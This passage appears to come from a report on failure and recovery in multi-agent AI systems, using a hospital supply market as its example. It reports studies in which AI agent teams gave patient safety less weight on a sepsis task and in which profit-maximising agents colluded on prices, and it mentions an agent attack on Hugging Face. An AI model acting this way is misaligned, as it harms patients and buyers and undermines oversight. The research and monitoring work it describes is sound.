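Mnemosyne also favours small repairs. In simulated factory schedules, a local repair after a machine breakdown changed about 7 operations on average, compared with about 60 when the system recalculated the whole schedule, though the recalculated schedules finished sooner. In an open market, a small repair also requires fewer other companies to change their plans.

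### Safe retries

Before undoing anything, an agent will usually retry a step that seems to have failed. This is risky because the step may have worked. If the hospital's bank pays the deposit but its confirmation gets lost, a second request could make the bank pay again.

Request identifiers prevent this. The agent attaches a unique identifier to the payment request, and the bank stores it with the result. If another request arrives with the same identifier, the bank returns the stored result without moving any money. The agent can therefore retry safely even though it cannot tell whether the request or the reply was lost.

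The method assumes that the second request carries the same code as the first. Ordinary software can usually ensure this, but a language-model agent restored from a checkpoint writes its request from scratch and may change the wording, the reference or the identifier itself. As with active copies, turning off the model's random choices does not guarantee identical text.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that recognised repeated identifiers. In all ten runs where the software restored the agent to a point before the payment, the agent generated a new identifier and so made a duplicate payment. None of the ten runs without a restore produced a duplicate. The paper also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees each tool call takes effect only once.

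The hospital can avoid the problem by keeping the model out of the retry:

1. Code builds the identifier from facts that stay the same, such as the order number and the name of the step.
2. It saves the identifier and the complete request outside the checkpoint before sending anything.
3. If no reply comes, it sends the saved request again.
4. If the agent restarts, code looks up the step in the saved records before letting the model write a new request.

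The saved record also helps when the restored agent makes a different decision. Suppose it now tries to pay €900 instead of €820, using the same identifier. A bank that checks only the identifier would return the old result, and the agent might proceed as if it had paid €900. The bank should therefore reject a repeated identifier with different contents, and the agent should treat the new amount as a separate decision. Zheng and colleagues propose having a second model judge whether a new request means the same as an earlier one. They had not built or tested this, and the second model could make mistakes too.

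Identifiers work only if the other party, here the bank, supports them and keeps them for longer than the agent might keep retrying. If a supplier does not support them, the agent should ask before retrying whether the supplier already has an order from the hospital. This can still lead to a duplicate order, because the original may still be on its way when the supplier answers no.

### When other people own the steps

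A company can order a compensation internally, but it often has to request one from another company. The supplier may refuse to return the deposit or may no longer exist. The hospital needs to agree on cancellation terms before the first step takes effect, or have a third party hold the money until all the steps succeed. It also needs a plan for a compensation that fails, since the saga pattern by itself does not provide one.

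A remedy may not reach the agent that needs it. Bhatia and Neuman point out that SagaLLM keeps its compensations in the plan, which works only if one agent knows the whole workflow. When the gown supplier hires a steriliser, the steriliser receives a permission to act but never sees the hospital's plan. They propose writing the remedy into the permission itself. A permission to charge the hospital €820 would also state how to return the money if the order fails. A distant agent would then know what to do, but it is unsettled who would be legally responsible for doing it.

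An agent's permission to act can expire before recovery begins. A hospital agent that needs to cancel an order after three days can't use a credential that expired within hours. A separate permission that allows only cancellations and refunds could last longer with less risk. Conversely, a stored credential can keep granting access long after its user meant that access to end, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*. An agent restored from a checkpoint should therefore check its current permissions instead of relying on the saved ones. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving agents' state than on recovering it.

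Reliable recovery might also make agents careless. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that developers may weaken the checks before an action if it is easy to undo, although nobody has measured this effect in working systems. They propose counting each compensation against the reputation of the agent whose mistake made it necessary. A market that adopts this should distinguish mistakes from bad luck, or agents may avoid compensating when they should.

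Some losses leave a decision that software should not make alone. If no courier is free, the hospital could lose its €50 fee, pay far more for express delivery, or postpone operations. Only postponing operations affects patients, and software that minimises cost might choose it. Bhatia and Neuman recommend giving a person a short summary of what the agents have completed, what they have undone, what is still pending and what cannot be reversed. An audit log contains the same facts but is little use to someone with ten minutes to decide.

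That person may be asleep when the summary arrives, so the hospital should name a deputy in advance and choose a default that keeps its options open, such as paying the supplier a small fee to hold the gowns until morning.

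## Failures that arise from interaction, and ways to contain them

Recovery methods replace, reverse or repeat something that went wrong. When a failure comes from how correctly working agents interact, there may be nothing to repair. Suppose every steriliser in the gown market is busy with routine work when an urgent order arrives. Backup copies of the sterilisers' agents would hold the same full schedules. Three differently written schedulers would all answer, correctly, "no free slot before Thursday". Masking a wrong output with a right one can't help when every output is already right. The remedy has to change the interaction, for example by limiting how fast agents act or changing which jobs they take first.

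### Resource poaching in the Contract Net

The busy sterilisers are a case of resource poaching, which happens because a supplier can rank only the announcements it has already received. Suppose a market has four sterilisers, and at 8:00 on Monday buyers announce four routine 72-hour jobs, each with priority 2 out of 10. Every steriliser takes one. At 10:00, two urgent jobs arrive with priorities 8 and 9. They need only 6 hours each but have to wait 70 hours, until Thursday morning. If two sterilisers had stayed free until 10:00, the urgent jobs would have finished by 16:00 on Monday, and two routine jobs would have started 8 hours late.

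Klein and Dellarocas proposed using the gap in average priority between waiting jobs and jobs in progress as a warning sign. Here, waiting jobs average 8.5 and jobs in progress average 2. A monitor should check that the gap lasts, since any urgent job creates a brief gap when it arrives.

Once the monitor detects the problem, it can instruct the sterilisers to interrupt their routine jobs and bid for the urgent ones. Interrupting a job wastes work if the job cannot resume where it stopped. It also breaks promises to the routine buyers, because bids are binding. An open market would therefore need contracts that allow interruptions and set a price for them.

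Sterilisers can also avoid the problem by waiting longer before they choose a job. Two hours would have been enough on that Monday, but only by luck. If urgent jobs arrive at random, once every 20 hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives during a wait of w hours is

1 − e^(−w/20)

This is about 10% for two hours and 39% for ten, and every routine job starts later. The wait also has to be mandatory for all sterilisers, because any that wait voluntarily will lose work to those that don't.

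Both remedies assume that priorities are set honestly. In a market, each buyer sets the priority of its own orders and can mark them all as urgent. Charging for priority discourages this, but a rich hospital's routine order may then go ahead of a small clinic's emergency order.

### Feedback and the 2010 flash crash

In a feedback loop, agents respond to a signal that their own actions change. On 6 May 2010, such a loop contributed to the "flash crash", in which the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss.

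WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the findings of two US regulators. A trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High volume usually means that there are many buyers, but that day fast automated traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. The program responded by selling faster.

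A simplified model shows how such a loop can run away. Let B be the volume from everyone else's trading each minute, and suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands k times within the minute. Then:

next minute's volume = B + 0.09 × k × this minute's volume

If k is 5, the volume settles at B / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times B. If k is 12, the multiplier is 1.08, so the volume and the program's sales keep growing until the order runs out or something stops them.

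Shortly after 2:45 pm, the exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover. The pause helped even though the original seller's program kept selling until 2:51. But the pause did not protect linked markets, and a second shortage of buyers developed in individual shares.

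The regulators' account does not rule out faults. A program that ignores price is poorly designed for a large sale, and other explanations of the crash include errors in trading systems and deliberate manipulation. But repairing one program would not have changed how the fast traders reacted to falling prices.

Regulators afterwards extended such circuit breakers to individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first version, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes across all US exchanges if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which prevents trades in a share after a large, sudden price move.

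### How errors spread from agent to agent

Errors can multiply when agents reuse each other's messages. Suppose each agent that accepts a false delivery date passes it on to five others, and each of them adopts it with probability 0.3. One error then produces, on average,

5 × 0.3 = 1.5

new ones. By the tenth step, the average is about 58 new errors per step, although growth slows once messages start to reach agents that already hold the false date. If a check halves the adoption rate to 15%, each error produces only 0.75 new ones. The average total, including the first error, is then

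1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

The same calculation applies to malicious instructions that agents pass on, so a check can be worth having even if it misses half of what it should stop.

Even with an average of 1.5, some errors die out by chance. The probability that none of the first five agents adopts the error is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and about 32% of chains eventually die out. A market could therefore pass a few tests with planted errors and still be at risk of a large outbreak.

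The calculation assumes that an agent passes an error on only once. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled agents that may keep repeating it. In each round, an agent that holds the error drops it with probability δ, and an agent without it adopts it from each neighbour that holds it with probability β. While few agents hold the error, it spreads if

βρ > δ

Here ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. It is the spectral radius of the matrix that records who sends messages to whom, and it equals 5 for six agents that all write to each other. In the earlier example, δ = 1, so every agent drops the error after one round. If agents drop it with a probability of only 0.2 per round, halving β to 0.15 is no longer enough, because βρ = 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 is greater than 0.2. The number of agents with the error would initially grow by a factor of 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.55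 per round.

Low correction rates appear to be common. When Xie and colleagues fitted this model to groups with four different structures, δ was at most 0.025, and the error eventually reached between 82% and 100% of the agents. The threshold is less useful for a line of agents where messages travel only one way, because ρ is zero but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

The defence is software that traces claims from message to message and intervenes when a false one spreads. It prevented the error from persisting to the end in at least 89% of runs, without changing which agents could communicate. It requires access to the agents' messages, which is easy for the owner of a team to get but not for a participant in an open market.

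### How much the communication structure matters

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It used the execution records to estimate the extra work that coordination errors caused.

| Team structure | Error amplification (single agent = 1) | Extra reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work alone and software joins their answers | 17.2 | 58% |
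| Agents debate as equals | 7.8 | 263% |
| A coordinator directs agents who can also talk to each other | 5.1 | 515% |
| A coordinator directs agents who cannot talk to each other | 4.4 | 285% |

The agents with the highest figure never communicated, so their errors could not have spread through messages. Each agent's mistakes went straight into the result because nobody compared their answers. A coordinator could catch some of these mistakes, but the system would need many more turns.

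These ratios overstate the difference in final results. By Kim and colleagues' other measure, which counts failed tasks, errors rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Teams whose agents worked separately completed 37.0% of tasks, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. Once the analysis accounted for other differences between the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

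The type of task mattered more. A coordinated team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. The models tested, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current ones. A later paper, *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), cites studies in which moderately sparse communication worked best because it limited errors while letting useful information through.

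### When nobody takes responsibility

A team of agents may miss an error it could have caught if each agent regards checking as someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same task to one agent and to a team with a project manager and eight coders. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

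The two goals conflicted. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams usually gave safety less weight. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With Opus 4.7 the gap was 36 points, and with the less capable Sonnet 4.6 it was about 1 point.

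Part of this pattern reversed on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points. So how a model behaves on its own, or in a team on one task, is a poor predictor of how a team will behave on another task.

The transcripts of the sepsis task suggest why teams did worse. Coders concentrated on their own parts of the program. Teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, less often noticed that it harmed patients, and less often tried to fix the harm once they noticed it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, but only 3.9 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours, which therefore account for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker for the recommender,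 where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Several plausible remedies were unreliable:

- A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others.
- Reviews by other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not reliably help, even when the instructions asked reviewers to consider safety.
- Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

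The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead, who could change any part of the program, with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Adding the lead increased testing and repair. The specification did not increase either, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious. Even with both, an 8-point gap remained on the recommender with Opus 4.6. The study used only Claude models, and all its agents worked for the same team.

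In the gown market, nobody can edit every company's software, but a contract can cover some of a safety lead's duties. It can make the gown supplier responsible for sterility, even if the supplier hires a subcontractor, and give the supplier the right to test and reject the subcontractor's work.

### Separate agents and shared resources

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to an open market by giving each user a separate agent. The agents had different goals but shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four settings, these teams produced worse group outcomes than one coordinator that served every user.

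In the computing test, agents shared a budget too small for all their users' jobs. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Agents also became less active as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead that ranked jobs by value helped at every team size, and teams with four or eight users then did better than the coordinator.

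In the clinic, an agent with an urgent patient had to reschedule another patient's routine appointment. The agents often had the information they needed but did not act on it. In 80% of the cases where facts about a patient arrived over several calls and the patient missed the deadline, at least one agent on the Opus 5 team eventually had all the facts. Direct messages did not help this team, which succeeded 81.0% of the time without them and 69.5% with them in the runs available for comparison. Agents could read the shared patient notes in both cases. Clearer booking instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

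A third setting involved group orders and bookings, such as a shared meal delivery. One user's agent would send a request, but the agent placing the order often did so before the message had entered its context. Paliskara and colleagues changed the platform so that an agent could not check out while it had unread messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases with this change, the agents honoured the request in 73.1% of them, compared with 45.5% in a rerun without the change.

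The right remedy therefore depended on the setting. Allowing only a lead agent to check out did no better than rerunning the group order. A single coordinator is also an unrealistic standard for many open systems, because competing companies would have to show it their private requests and let it decide between them.

### Limits on rates and spending

Reid and colleagues observe that as systems become more open, controls become harder for any one organisation to apply. Rate and spending limits are the main exception, because each party can set its own.

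Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A limit on each agent's requests would have reduced the load, and the service could have enforced it without knowing the agents' goals.

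Even if each of 1,000 agents is limited to ten queries a minute, a matchmaker can receive 10,000 queries a minute. It therefore has to divide its total capacity among its users, preferably by principal, so that nobody gains capacity by registering more agents. Similarly, a spending limit of €10,000 a day on the hospital's agent keeps the loss from a runaway loop to about €10,000 at most, provided someone checks the agent's purchases daily.

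Either limit also stops legitimate surges. After a major accident, the hospital may need €50,000 of supplies within an hour. A person could approve an exception, but only if someone is available.

### Circuit breakers and false halts

A gown market could pause new orders when hourly demand exceeds a threshold. This would interrupt a loop in which longer delivery times lead hospitals to order extra stock, which lengthens delivery times further. It could also stop a cascade of timeouts from generating more repeat orders.

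Any threshold will cause some false halts. If ordinary demand crosses it by chance once in 1,000 hours, a market that never closes will halt about nine times a year without cause. If a real runaway loop happens once a year, roughly nine out of ten halts are false. A higher threshold causes fewer false halts but lets real loops grow for longer.

Financial markets faced this problem on 24 August 2015, when, according to Financial Advisor, US markets paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times, compared with fewer than ten on a usual day. Many of these pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the funds' pauses to a surge in trading and a shortage of willing buyers and sellers, so they were not simply random errors. But Fortune (2016) reports that the SEC later changed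 how exchanges set some reference prices at the start of the day, partly to prevent unnecessary pauses unrelated to volatility.

A halt also harms those who had no part in the loop, such as a hospital that runs out of gowns during the pause. The market could exempt emergency orders, but buyers would then have a reason to call every order an emergency.

The marketplace's operator can run a circuit breaker. If buyers can move to another market, the operators of both markets have to coordinate their halts, as US exchanges do under common rules. If there is no operator, a hospital can pause only its own agent.

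### Isolation

Isolation limits how many agents an error can reach. In the earlier example, cutting the number of recipients from five to three reduces the new errors per agent from 1.5 to 0.9. The average chain then ends after ten cases, even if the agents' judgement doesn't improve. An owner can isolate an agent further by running it on a separate network or disconnecting it after an alarm.

Isolating agents also limits how far useful messages travel. A warning about contaminated gowns would reach fewer hospitals, and an agent without internet access cannot check a licence in a public register. In an open market, each owner can isolate its own agents, but it can protect itself from other owners' agents only by refusing their messages.

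Blocking messages may also fail to stop agents from influencing each other through the market. Anthropic placed three to eight profit-maximising agents in a pricing game. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Isolation could prevent this only by hiding the prices, which buyers need to see.

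The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which METR found both individual misconduct and coordination, fits no single class of failure.

### Diversity of models and inputs

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their software project. This resembles common-mode failure, except that the choice can be reasonable for each agent and harmful only because so many make it.

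In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents kept avoiding a road after a shared warning, even though it had become the less crowded one. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged under an hour per journey, but no agent did. The paper attributes the pattern to similar models receiving the same information. It recommends testing whole populations of agents, because choices that look sensible individually can produce a poor result together.

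Using different models could help, but it may also mean using weaker ones. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in a preliminary test on web research, coordinated teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Debating teams gained 2 points, mostly because of the stronger model. In an open market, nobody can require hospitals to choose different models, and each hospital has a reason to choose the best one.

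Varying the agents' inputs takes fewer resources. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. The researchers gave either the same random number to the whole group or a different one to each agent. With two of the models, different numbers led to markedly better use of the capacity, although the agents chose each service about as often overall as they did with a shared number. A matchmaker could similarly give each buyer a different time to retry. Some buyers would wait longer, and the method fails if agents ignore their assigned times.

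### Changes to the protocol

A change to the protocol can remove the cause of a failure instead of limiting its damage. The waiting period for sterilisers and the block on checking out with unread messages both work this way. Such rules can also do harm. If an agent must read every message before ordering, a competitor could delay the order by sending messages constantly, so the rule would need an exception or a limit on messages.

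The marketplace's operator can impose a new protocol on its members. A standards body can publish one for several markets, but adoption may be slow and partial. Any rule that disadvantages those who follow it, as the waiting period does, also needs sanctions for those who ignore it.

### Monitoring the whole population

Some failures are visible only across the whole population of agents. Without having to find a faulty agent, a population monitor for the gown market could track the priorities of waiting and active jobs, the number of orders per hour, the share of buyers choosing the same supplier, and how many new agents repeat a claim for each agent that has already made it.

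How much warning such a monitor can give depends on the system. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied simulated crises among language-model agents. They replaced different sets of actions with safe ones, reran the simulation, and calculated how much each action had contributed to the crisis. In a simulated economy, when 90% of the risk had built up, typically 46% to 79% of the time before the crisis still remained. In a simulated financial market, only 3% to 22% remained. People might have time to respond in the economy, but the market would need an automatic circuit breaker.

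A small group of agents usually contributed much of the risk, so a monitor might recommend limits for those agents instead of halting everyone. However, Tang and colleagues could rerun their simulations and knew which alternative actions were safe. A monitor in a real market would have neither advantage, so it would have to rely on less certain signs and might restrict agents that had done nothing wrong.

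Monitoring can also expose sensitive information. A hospital's orders reveal how busy it is, and a supplier's free capacity is useful to competitors. Companies could report only totals, such as the number of waiting jobs at each priority, but then the monitor could not easily trace a problem or detect false reports. A marketplace's operator can collect this information from its members, and a regulator could require it from several markets. Where neither exists, a voluntary group could publish the totals, but each hospital would still have to decide whether to stop ordering.
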